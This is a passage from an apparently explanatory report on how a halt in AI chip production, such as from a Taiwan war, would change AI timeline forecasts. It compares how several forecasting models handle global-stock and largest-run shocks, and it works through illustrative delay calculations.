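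To add a global-stock shock, a user has to work out what fraction of the world's stock is missing and lower the leader's compute by the same fraction. Training, experiments and automated programming then all shrink together, because each gets a fixed percentage of that compute. For a largest-run shock, the user has to override these percentages to protect the training run. If the company replaces the lost chips with chips from its own experiments, $C_{\text{train}}$ stays on trend while $C_{\text{exp}}$ falls further. If it rents chips from others, both can stay closer to trend.

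The timeline model's developers considered letting it choose the best division of compute, but "best" was hard to define. If the goal is to have the strongest possible AI model on 31 December, the company should use all its chips for experiments for the first part of the year and then switch entirely to training. Real companies have no such single deadline. Any attempt to calculate how an AI company would respond to a halt would face the same difficulty.

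#### The training run becomes explicit

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the revised version that the group published in August 2026. This version explicitly simulates the training run of the leading AI model. The company now has to train a model before it benefits from better software, whereas previously its AI capabilities rose as soon as researchers found the improvement. This change makes very fast progress less likely.

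The AI Futures Project made this change partly to study policies that slow AI development by reducing the compute available for it. The same change could be used to model a supply shock. A policy might force a company to use fewer chips than it has, whereas a halt in production leaves it with all its chips but without those it expected to add. The compute series should therefore flatten after the shock, once chips already on their way to data centres have arrived. Halving it from its present level would model a much worse event.

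The August version also offers three ways to estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate programming. They extrapolate the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and the leading company's revenue, respectively. All three depend on effective compute, so a user can apply the same loss of chips to each. The revenue method has an extra weakness in a supply shock because it relies on a past pattern in which revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A company that moved chips from serving customers to training a better model could gain points while losing revenue.

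The group now displays the capabilities index by default, partly because the idea that "training compute" alone determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP also gives reason to doubt that idea.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simpler link, tying progress to OpenAI's total spending on compute. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of the task lengths AI can handle.

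### Forecasts that assume nothing gets in the way

The August update also made the AI Futures Project's dates conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group gives government intervention to slow AI down as an example of what this excludes. It prefers such forecasts because it considers them more informative than guessing how likely each possible slowdown is.

It is unclear whether this condition excludes a war that stops chip production. It could, because a world at war is not developing AI as fast as the technology allows. But a loss of chips could also count as a change in what is technically feasible, in which case the forecast should cover the war. In practice, the compute series contains no sudden loss of supply, so the published dates assume that chips keep arriving. The series had not changed since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, one of the developers,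 expected more investment in AI than it implies.

The forecast timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI now helps with the research. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, then select the simulations from the existing model that match this number. In those simulations, the median date for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is February 2027. After weighing other methods and evidence, all the forecasters expect it to arrive in 2027.

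This forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, that condition does not exclude a supply shock, because an earthquake or an invasion would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI. The forecast nevertheless takes its compute from the same model. Omitting a supply shock matters less over such a short horizon. Chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation, so a supply halt that began in January 2027 would hardly affect the leading company's compute before the median date.

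Several of the methods that support the November forecast have no compute variable. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line and reaches the milestone in July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report and reaches it in mid-2028. These trends rose while the company's compute was growing several-fold a year, so extending them implicitly assumes that this growth continues. To include a supply shock, a forecaster would have to adjust the trend manually, using one of the other models to estimate by how much.

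### War as a separate event

The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes forecasters for seldom stating how they treat a war over Taiwan. The AI Futures Project, for example, says its earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed that the forecasts excluded such slowdowns.

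Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders are an exception. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they list ten things that must all go right and multiply their probabilities. Five concern technology, such as inventing suitable algorithms and greatly expanding chip and power production. The other five are that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression do not derail progress. They give a 70 percent chance that war does not derail it, and assume that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by a handful of years.

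This method makes the assumption about war easy to find and change. The assumption has little effect on the result. The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent, and would multiply to about 0.6 percent if war were impossible. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the estimate now looks far too low, but another forecaster could use the same war term in a forecast with a higher overall probability, where it would change the result by more percentage points.

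A probability of derailment is less useful for estimating when AI would arrive after a war. A five-year delay counts only if it pushes arrival past the fixed deadline of 2043, so a war in 2027 might leave time to recover, while the same war in 2040 would not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also tie the delay to the loss of a manufacturer and have no variable for the chips already installed. Their estimated delay of a handful of years would be the same whether the largest run used 1 percent of the stock or half of it, although the headroom would differ by a factor of 50.

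### How to enter each kind of shock

The table shows which settings a user would change in the models that contain compute.

| Model | Global-stock shock | Largest-run shock |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Not possible directly, because the model has no world stock | Lower the spending or the FLOP per dollar by the part of the loss that consolidation cannot offset |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Remove new chips and keep the run's fraction on its planned path | Remove new chips and let the fraction rise to its ceiling |
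| GATE | Stop investment in compute and fix the training share at its previous path | Stop investment in compute and let the model choose the training share again |
| *AI 2027* compute forecast | Set chip production to zero and keep the forecast shares | Set production to zero and raise the leader's share, the part used for training, or both |
| AI Futures Model | Lower all the leader's compute in proportion to the world stock | Lower training compute only by the unrecovered loss, and set experiment compute separately |

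Users of Bio Anchors would naturally apply a chip shock to the largest training run, because the model contains no other quantity to reduce. In Davidson's model and the *AI 2027* forecast, users can easily apply the shock to the global chip stock, since they have to change only the supply. The result of an exercise can therefore depend on which quantity is easiest to reduce in the chosen model.

### The case for lowering world compute

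Developers use the same chips for training, experiments and serving customers. When chips become scarce, each of these uses becomes more expensive, and a developer has no obvious reason to spare the largest run from cuts. When Anthropic ran short of chips in 2026, it used its next batch mainly to serve customers. If other developers did the same after a halt, their largest runs might shrink at least as much as their other uses of chips.

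Research also depends on the wider supply of chips. If a company cancels experiments to keep its training run on trend, it protects its training compute but slows algorithmic progress, the other factor in effective compute. A model that lowers all compute in proportion accounts for this slowdown only crudely, while a model that changes only the training run omits it.

The largest training run eventually depends on chip production too, because it cannot use more chips than exist. Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's spare compute, the two kinds of shock produce nearly the same result.

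None of this explains why the run share should stay on its old path in the first years of a halt. That path reflects thousands of decisions companies made while expecting new chips every quarter, and they would reconsider those decisions in a halt. Much of the stock is also used for work that has little to do with frontier models. According to Epoch AI, the stock probably includes chips that run open-weight language models, recommend posts and advertisements, and power models for biology, robotics, sound and video. Shrinking the largest run in proportion to the stock assumes that its developer would accept a smaller model rather than outbid any of these users for chips.

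### The case for lowering only the largest run

The other approach starts from the fact that the best AI model's capabilities depend on the compute and methods used to build it. Chips used to recommend videos do not improve it. If a developer has enough chips for its next training run, losing millions of other chips does not make the resulting model less capable. On this view, forecasters should model only whether the developer can still get the chips it needs.

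Developers can also take a larger share of the supply, as the first *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If the world's operating stock tripled to 16 million over that year, OpenAI's share rose from about 7.5 percent to 11 percent, and the growth in world compute explains only part of OpenAI's growth.

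However, OpenAI gained that share by taking more than its previous proportion of *new* chips. It added 1.3 million H100e, about 12 percent of the almost 11 million added worldwide, without anyone else giving up a working chip. In a complete halt, there would be no new chips to divide. To go from 11 to 15 percent of the 2025 stock, OpenAI would have needed about 700,000 H100e from other users, more than twice what Anthropic obtained at Colossus 1. The peacetime record is therefore weak evidence that a developer could keep gaining share as quickly after a shock.

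It is better evidence about partial shocks. If factories outside Taiwan still delivered a third of the expected chips, a rich developer could buy an unusually large share of those chips, much as OpenAI did in 2025.

A largest-run shock is easiest to defend for the part of the growth that chips the developer already controls can cover. A run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 9 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and the company would not have needed a seller or a court order to move the rest. For growth beyond that, a modeller has to assume something about leases, mergers or governments, and none of the timeline models discussed here has a variable for them.

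## How much shorter is the delay if only the largest run's trend is shocked?

How much shorter the delay is depends on the size of the training run being forecast. In the example below, chip production stops for three years and a developer can gather existing chips. A run 20 times today's size arrives on time, and one 100 times today's size arrives about a year and a half late. A run 10,000 times today's size arrives three years late, the same delay as if nobody had gathered chips. The example is illustrative and uses rounded inputs; it is not a published estimate.

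### The identity behind the example

The size of the largest run is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{largest run} = \text{run share} \times \text{stock} \times \text{duration} \times \text{speed}$$

Speed here means the operations per second that one H100e actually achieves, which is its peak rate multiplied by utilisation. Newer, faster chips count as more H100e, so they raise the stock rather than the speed.

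A halt in production acts directly on only one of the four, the stock. Its effect on the largest run depends on what developers do with the other three. The example uses these inputs:

- The stock grows 2.5-fold a year before the halt, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing.
- The largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range of four to six for frontier training compute.
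- Duration and speed stay constant, so the run share has to grow 4.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.8-fold a year.
- Headroom is 25 when the halt begins. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes that a company could muster 10 to 40 percent of the existing chips for one distributed run. For a run share of 1 percent, that means a headroom of 10 to 40, and 25 is the midpoint.
- Production stops completely for three years and no chips drop out of use. The stock then grows 2.5-fold a year again.

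### Three rules for the run share

Under the *frozen share* rule, the run share stays where it was when production stopped, then starts growing again when production resumes. The largest run doesn't grow for three years.

Under the *share on trend* rule, which is the global-stock shock, the run share keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, as it would have without the halt. The largest run still grows during the halt, but 1.8-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. After three years it is 5.8 times its original size instead of 91 times.

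Under the *run on trend* rule, the developer gathers as many chips as it needs to keep the run growing 4.5-fold a year, until the run reaches the ceiling share. This is the largest-run shock. Since the stock is no longer growing, the run share must also grow 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives this rule some support for the first year or two, although it assumes that laboratories' total compute is still growing.

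The table shows the delay under each rule, in years.

| Run needed, as a multiple of today's | Years until it is reached without a halt | Delay with a frozen share | Delay with the share on trend | Delay with the run on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Applying the shock to the largest run's trend instead of the global chip stock therefore shortens the forecast delay by almost two years for a run 20 times today's size, by less than five months for a run 100 times today's size, and not at all for the two largest sizes. The difference is larger when the comparison is with a forecast that holds the largest run's share of chips fixed, but few developers would keep that share exactly the same during a shortage.

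### Why gathering chips helps only for a while

Consolidation lets a developer use its headroom early. It doesn't create any headroom.

Without a halt, the developer reaches a run 100 times today's size after 3.1 years, when the chip stock has grown 16.5-fold and the run's share of it has grown sixfold. With a halt and the run on trend, the largest run reaches 25 times today's size after 2.1 years. It has then reached its ceiling share, so it stays at that size for ten months until production restarts. The run 100 times today's size needs four times as many chips as the developer can get from the old stock, and the stock takes 1.5 years to grow fourfold. That run is therefore possible 4.5 years after the halt began, about 1.5 years late.

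The same steps give a formula for the delay. If $D$ is the length of the halt in years, $M$ the size of the run needed as a multiple of today's, and $H$ the headroom, then

$$\text{delay} = D + \frac{\ln(M/H)}{\ln 2.5} - \frac{\ln M}{\ln 4.5}$$

The first two terms give the date when the run becomes possible after a halt, because the developer must wait for production to restart and then for the stock to grow enough to cover what headroom can't. The last term is the date when the run would have happened without the halt. For $M = 100$, the delay is $3 + 1.51 - 3.06 = 1.45$ years.

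With a three-year halt, the formula applies to runs between 25 and about 3,800 times today's size. Smaller runs aren't delayed because existing chips are enough for them. Just above 25 times, the delay jumps to about ten months because the run has to wait for new chips from the factories. So a forecaster who isn't sure whether a milestone needs a run 20 or 30 times today's size can't be sure whether the halt would delay it.

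The upper limit comes from what would have happened in peacetime. A run share that grows 1.8-fold a year uses up a headroom of 25 in 5.5 years, when the largest run is

$$25^{\ln 4.5 / \ln 1.8} \approx 3{,}800$$

times today's. From then on, even the undisturbed run can grow only as fast as the stock. For any larger run, the developer needs the ceiling share with or without the halt, so the only thing that matters is when the stock is large enough. The halt postpones that by three years.

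Under the share-on-trend rule, the largest run's share also reaches the ceiling, but more slowly. After a halt, it gets there when the run is about 240 times today's size. Beyond that size, the global-stock and largest-run shocks give identical delays because the share is at the ceiling under both rules.

The 10,000-fold run is mainly useful for showing this pattern. It would need a chip stock 400 times today's, or about 17 billion H100e from a starting point of 42 million. Epoch AI expects growth to slow well before that, because each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment. If growth slows in peacetime, the undisturbed run arrives later than the table shows.

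#### A permanent slowdown has a different effect

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also finds longer delays for more distant milestones. In its main scenario, OpenAI's compute grows more slowly from about 2028 and never returns to its old growth rate. AI reaches 50 percent reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80 percent reliability seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Nearer milestones are delayed less because more of the progress toward them happens while compute is still growing quickly.

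In that model, more distant milestones are delayed longer because the slower path keeps falling further behind the old one. If growth instead halts temporarily and then fully returns to its old rate, the delay can't exceed the length of the halt. The assumption about recovery therefore matters at least as much as the assumption about consolidation.

#### From the size of a run to what the model can do

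Better models come from better algorithms as well as larger runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that, with unchanged methods, a run 100 times larger lets a model complete tasks about eight times as long. That estimate is based on only two families of open models. The paper also estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train an equally good model about 3.5-fold each year.

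If methods kept improving through the halt, the delay to a given capability would be shorter than the delay to a given run. Developers would reach the capability that the 100-fold run would have had after 3.1 years of better methods 1.6 years late instead of three years late with a frozen share, and seven months late instead of a year and a half late with the run on trend. Consolidation would therefore shorten the delay by about 12 months instead of 18. These figures assume that research continues at the same speed, although researchers also need chips for their experiments.

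### How much headroom there really is

Headroom affects runs of moderate size more than any other input does. The next table varies only the headroom and keeps the three-year halt and the run-on-trend rule. Delays are in years.

| Headroom | 20 times today's run | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

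With a headroom of 3, even the 20-fold run is a full three years late under all three rules. Without a halt, the largest run would have reached its ceiling share after less than two years, at about 17 times today's size, so a run 20 times today's size would have depended on new chips anyway.

A headroom of 3 is plausible. If the ceiling share is 10 percent and no run has been larger than Grok 4's, headroom at the end of 2026 is about 26. If the largest run has instead grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the same ceiling gives a headroom of 2.6. Consolidation could therefore shorten the delay by three years or not at all, depending on the size of today's largest run, which is uncertain.

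A headroom of 8 is the rough guess for what one company could gather by agreement. With that headroom, the global-stock and largest-run shocks both delay the 20-fold run by 2.0 years. The choice between them matters only for runs less than 13 times today's size. Consolidation would make a large difference only if today's largest run is small or a government steps in.

To keep the run on trend for the whole three years, the developer would need a headroom of 91, since 4.5^3 = 91. Shorter halts need far less. With a headroom of 25, a one-year halt would not delay the 100-fold run at all, and a halt of 20 months would delay it by about six weeks. (For short halts the formula can give a negative number, which means that there is no delay.)

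#### How fast peacetime growth uses up the headroom

The delay also depends on how fast the largest run is assumed to grow. With the run on trend, the 100-fold run is 1.2 years late at fourfold annual growth and 1.9 years late at sixfold growth. Faster growth makes the delay longer because the run would have arrived sooner without the shock.

The result changes much more if the largest run has been growing no faster than the stock. Suppose both grow 2.5-fold a year. In peacetime the run share stays constant and the developer never uses the headroom. By the end of a three-year halt, the developer needs 2.5^3 = 15.6 times as many chips as at the start, which a headroom of 25 covers. Once production restarts, the run and the stock again grow at the same rate, so the developer never reaches the ceiling. The largest-run shock then delays no milestone, however distant, while the global-stock shock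 delays every milestone by three years.

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes this case more realistic than it once seemed, but it also makes the date of the 100-fold run a less reliable way to predict when AI will reach a given capability.

### Lost chips, surviving factories and a slow start

The example assumes that every chip keeps working, that every factory stops and that the developer can start gathering chips immediately. The table gives the delay in years when one assumption changes at a time, with a headroom of 25 and the run on trend.

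| Change to the example | 20 times today's run | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Owners retire 10% of chips each year of the halt | 0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Every chip lasts exactly four years | 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Factories still deliver a third of the previous year's output | 0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Consolidation starts after six months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| The stock grows only twofold a year after the halt | 0 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
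| Production returns at once to its old path | 0 | 0.1 | less than 0.1 |

If owners retire a tenth of their chips each year, 73 percent of the stock is left when production restarts. Making up the difference takes about four months, which adds as much to the delay for the 100-fold and 10,000-fold runs. The 20-fold run still arrives on time, but about six weeks later the shrinking stock would have been too small for it.

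Dean's *Compute Forecast* assumes that chips are usable for roughly four years. If they all fail at exactly that age, 62 percent of the stock remains after three years without new chips. In peacetime, such losses are hard to notice because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to contribute less than half of total computing power about four years after their introduction.

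The partial halt assumes that surviving factories deliver a third of the output of the year before the shock. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that year's output was 60 percent of the stock, so these factories add 20 percent of the original stock each year. After three years the stock is 1.6 times its original size, and the largest run can be 40 times today's instead of 25. The delay for the 100-fold run falls to about 11 months. It would be 2.7 years if the largest run's share of the stock were frozen, so consolidation saves more time in this partial halt than in a complete one.

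A slow start delays only the runs that the old stock of chips can supply. If the developer spends the first six months negotiating with chip owners and connecting sites, and the largest run then grows 4.5-fold a year from its original size, the 20-fold run arrives six months late. The 100-fold run arrives no later than it would without the slow start, because the developer still reaches the ceiling share several months before the factories restart.

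#### What "growth resumes" means

In the basic example, production resumes where it left off, so the first year after the halt brings the chips that the world had expected in the first year of the halt, and so on. The recovery could be faster or slower than this. Damaged factories and a shortage of engineers, for example, could make the stock grow more slowly than before. If it grows only twofold a year, the 10,000-fold run is more than five years late, after a halt of three years.

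At the other extreme, production might return immediately to the level it would have reached without the shock. The world would then have lost three years of output but none of the later growth. Since recent chips make up most of a fast-growing stock, the lost output would soon be a small share of the total. The 100-fold run would be seven weeks late, and the 10,000-fold run only two weeks. To recover like this, chipmakers would have to keep expanding capacity throughout a halt in which they couldn't deliver anything. This is hard to imagine after a war that destroyed factories, but a little easier after a blockade, if companies had spent the three years building plants elsewhere.

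For distant milestones, a forecaster should therefore spend more effort on the recovery of chip production than on consolidation. The recovery assumption changes the date of the 10,000-fold run by about five years, while the choice of rule doesn't change it.

### Training for longer

The example keeps duration constant, so it attributes all of the run's extra growth to a rising run share. The historical record suggests that longer training was the larger part. Epoch AI has split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into its causes:

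| Cause | Growth per year | Where it appears in the identity |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | run share × stock |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | run share × stock, counted in H100e |
| Longer training | 1.53× | duration |
| Better utilisation | about 1.1× | speed |

More and faster chips together give growth of about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that this is close to the 2.3-fold growth of the world's stock of Nvidia chips, so the run share barely rose over the period. The utilisation figure is the least certain, because it is based on 22 models and its range includes no improvement.

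A developer can train for longer without any new chips. If training duration keeps growing 1.4-fold a year through the halt, the largest run grows 2.7-fold even if its share of the world's AI chips stays fixed. The delay for the 20-fold run then falls from three years to between 2.3 and 2.6 years, depending on how long a run can usefully last.

Developers can also increase the size of a run by training for longer, but not by much. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile while chips and algorithms improve at their historical rates, and that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027. A developer that now trains for 90 days could train three times as long. Multiplying this by the headroom of 25 in chips gives a total headroom of 75, and the formula then gives a delay of three months for the 100-fold run.

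The longer run offsets some of that gain, because a nine-month run ends six months later than a 90-day run that starts on the same day. The developer could therefore have the finished model up to nine months late, which is still well short of a year and a half. If frontier runs are already close to nine months long when the halt begins, the developer can gain very little by lengthening them.

### A calculation based on *AI 2027*

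In a forum discussion of the *AI 2027* scenario, one participant calculated what its leading company could do if the supply of new chips stopped in May 2025. At that point, the scenario's compute forecast has the company performing about 6.4×10^26 operations a month. If it never gets another chip, then over five years it performs

$$60 \times 6.4 \times 10^{26} \approx 4 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

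If the company merges with its American rivals immediately and triples its compute, it performs about 1.2×10^29 operations by May 2030. In the undisturbed scenario, it reaches the first total by March 2027 and the second in October 2027.

These two results describe different totals, so they don't show directly how much time the merger saves. The same monthly rates give the missing dates:

| Operations performed since May 2025 | Without a halt | Halt, no merger | Halt, with merger |
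|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^28 | by March 2027 | 2030 | early 2027 |
| 1.2×10^29 | October 2027 | about 2040 | 2030 |

The merged company reaches the smaller total roughly on time and the larger one about two and a half years late. The pattern is the same as in the three-year example, although here production never resumes. The merger acts as a headroom of 3, which is enough to reach a near milestone but soon runs out.

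The totals cover everything the company does with its chips over five years, including experiments and serving customers, so they are not the sizes of single training runs. No developer would train one model for that long. The totals also give operations from 2025 and 2030 equal weight, even though methods improve. The calculation assumes that the merger takes effect at once and that every chip works for the full five years, a year longer than the usable life in Dean's forecast.

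The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) simulates a partial halt in more detail. An invasion of Taiwan cuts chip deliveries to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. In the merger scenario, the government immediately gives the leading company its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. If the invasion comes in November 2026, the leader has performed 10^29 operations 33 months after May 2025 without a merger, or 3×10^29 after 41 months with one.

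The growth rates in the simulation imply that without an invasion the leader would have needed about 28 months for the smaller total and 39 for the larger. The delay is therefore about five months without a merger. With a merger, the delay is only two or three months, even for a total three times as large. The merged company reaches 10^29 operations about three months earlier than it would have without an invasion, because multiplying its compute by 2.5 equals nine months of normal growth.

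These delays are so short partly because the simulation follows the leader for only two years after the invasion. The reduced deliveries also grow 3.4-fold a year from the month of the invasion, as if the surviving factories could expand as quickly as the whole industry did in peacetime.

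## Does a larger training run make up for lost experiments and deployment?

A developer that keeps its largest training run on trend after a halt in chip supply can still fall behind if it takes the chips from its experiments, its AI research agents or the products that earn its revenue. In that case, a forecast that measures the shock only by its effect on the largest run underestimates the delay, because it leaves out these losses.

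### How developers divide their chips

Final training runs take up a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers whose stock market prospectuses disclosed what they spent on research compute.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
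| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI counts trial runs that prepare for a final run as experiments. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, its share would be about 12 percent.

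These are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers need time between runs to look at results. So final runs probably account for more than a tenth of the operations that OpenAI's research chips performed.

A company's research compute can grow while its flagship training run shrinks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although its spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

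The newest figures come from Anthropic, which spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. In September the company published a snapshot of its research, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week of July, AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work used about 6 percent. If R&D used 50 to 70 percent of Anthropic's total compute, AI-driven research used 6 to 8 percent of the total. Dean had forecast that the leading company would use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027, though the two categories may not match exactly.

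### A model in which experiments need chips

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* provides a simple way to estimate what lost experiments cost. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure progress by an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Their model has two equations:

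$$Y = F(A \times C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

In the first, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more experiment compute $E$. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up this progress, and $\beta$ sets how much harder each new improvement is to find than the last.

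Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Over time, the growth rate of $A$ therefore settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. Writing $g$ for growth rates,

$$g_Y = \gamma \left( g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E \right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute, $A \times C$, rises by 1 percent. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The growth of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth of R&D compute.

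#### The test on Llama and Qwen

The proportional result requires $\gamma$ to be constant. If it is, and the algorithms are held fixed, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family has models of several sizes trained with the same methods.

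A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text and the largest would have benefited from more. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent and gave a $\gamma$ of about 0.45.

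This support is modest because most of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The test also covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence on how much experiment compute matters to algorithmic progress, which is the main question after a halt.

#### The forecast

The paper's forecast that month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability will be delayed from 2029 to 2033 depends on OpenAI's spending plans. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the company's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They used OpenAI's own projections through 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

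Both dates are based on 2025 data and are later than the forecasts of November 2026. The gap between them also depends on $\gamma$ staying constant. When the researchers let it decline with scale, as the flattening line suggests it might, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

### If only the training run keeps growing

The same equations can represent a developer that protects its training run while its experiment compute stands still. Suppose that training and experiment compute had both been growing fourfold a year and that algorithms had been improving 3.5-fold, the rate estimated in the paper. Effective compute was then growing 14-fold a year. With experiment compute frozen, the growth rate of algorithms falls towards zero, and only the fourfold growth of training compute remains. The fraction of the original growth rate that survives in the long run is

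$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 4 + \ln 3.5} = \frac{1.39}{2.64} \approx 53\%$$

The slowdown is gradual because researchers keep finding improvements with the chips they have. Starting from $A = 1$ and an initial growth rate $g_0$ of $\ln 3.5$, or 1.25, the second equation gives

$$A(t) = (1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

The paper does not estimate $\beta$ separately. A value of 1 is consistent with its statement that algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute within months. The table shows three years of progress at that value.

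| Three years of | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 64× | 43× | 2,700× | none |
| Frozen experiments, training on trend | 64× | 4.8× | 300× | 10 months |
| Frozen experiments and frozen training | 1× | 4.8× | 4.8× | 2.4 years |

On these assumptions, a growing training run recovers about two thirds of the time the developer would otherwise lose. With $\beta$ at 0.5 or 2, the delay in the middle row is between seven months and a year. In that row, the developer also needs 64 times as many training chips, or longer runs. If the headroom is 25, as in the earlier example, and run duration doesn't change, the developer would reach its limit after 2.3 years.

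A largest-run shock that leaves algorithms on trend would show no delay until then, so it omits a real loss, though a small one in the first year. After 12 months with frozen experiments, algorithms have improved 2.3-fold instead of 3.5-fold, which puts the developer about two months behind.

#### Researchers and automated research

The main version of the model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. An appendix adds researchers' labour and gives it two thirds of the weight, an estimate from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. If experiment compute were frozen while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, algorithms would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year, whereas in the main version they would stop improving.

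Whitfill and colleagues also make a more important assumption, that there will be no software-only intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AIs that do AI research improve their own software, become better researchers, and speed up progress without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would stop working once this began. Their assumption was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now that AI does a substantial part of the leading developers' research.

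Chips may still explain much of the recent acceleration. METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute. After accounting for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. The calculation uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

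$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

If R&D compute halves while labour, both human and AI, stays the same, software progress slows by 27 percent.

### Taking the chips from experiments

If a developer moved chips from experiments to its training run, it would have less compute for experiments. The table shows results from the long-run version of Whitfill and colleagues' model for a developer that starts with 10 percent of its R&D compute in final training runs. It uses 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, the value that the paper takes from Ho and Whitfill for OpenAI, and gives each quantity relative to its value under the original division of compute.

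| Share for final training | Training compute | Experiment compute | Algorithms, long run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 20% | 2× | 0.89× | 0.89× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 5× | 0.56× | 0.57× | 2.9× |
| 80% | 8× | 0.22× | 0.24× | 1.9× |
| 95% | 9.5× | 0.06× | 0.06× | 0.6× |

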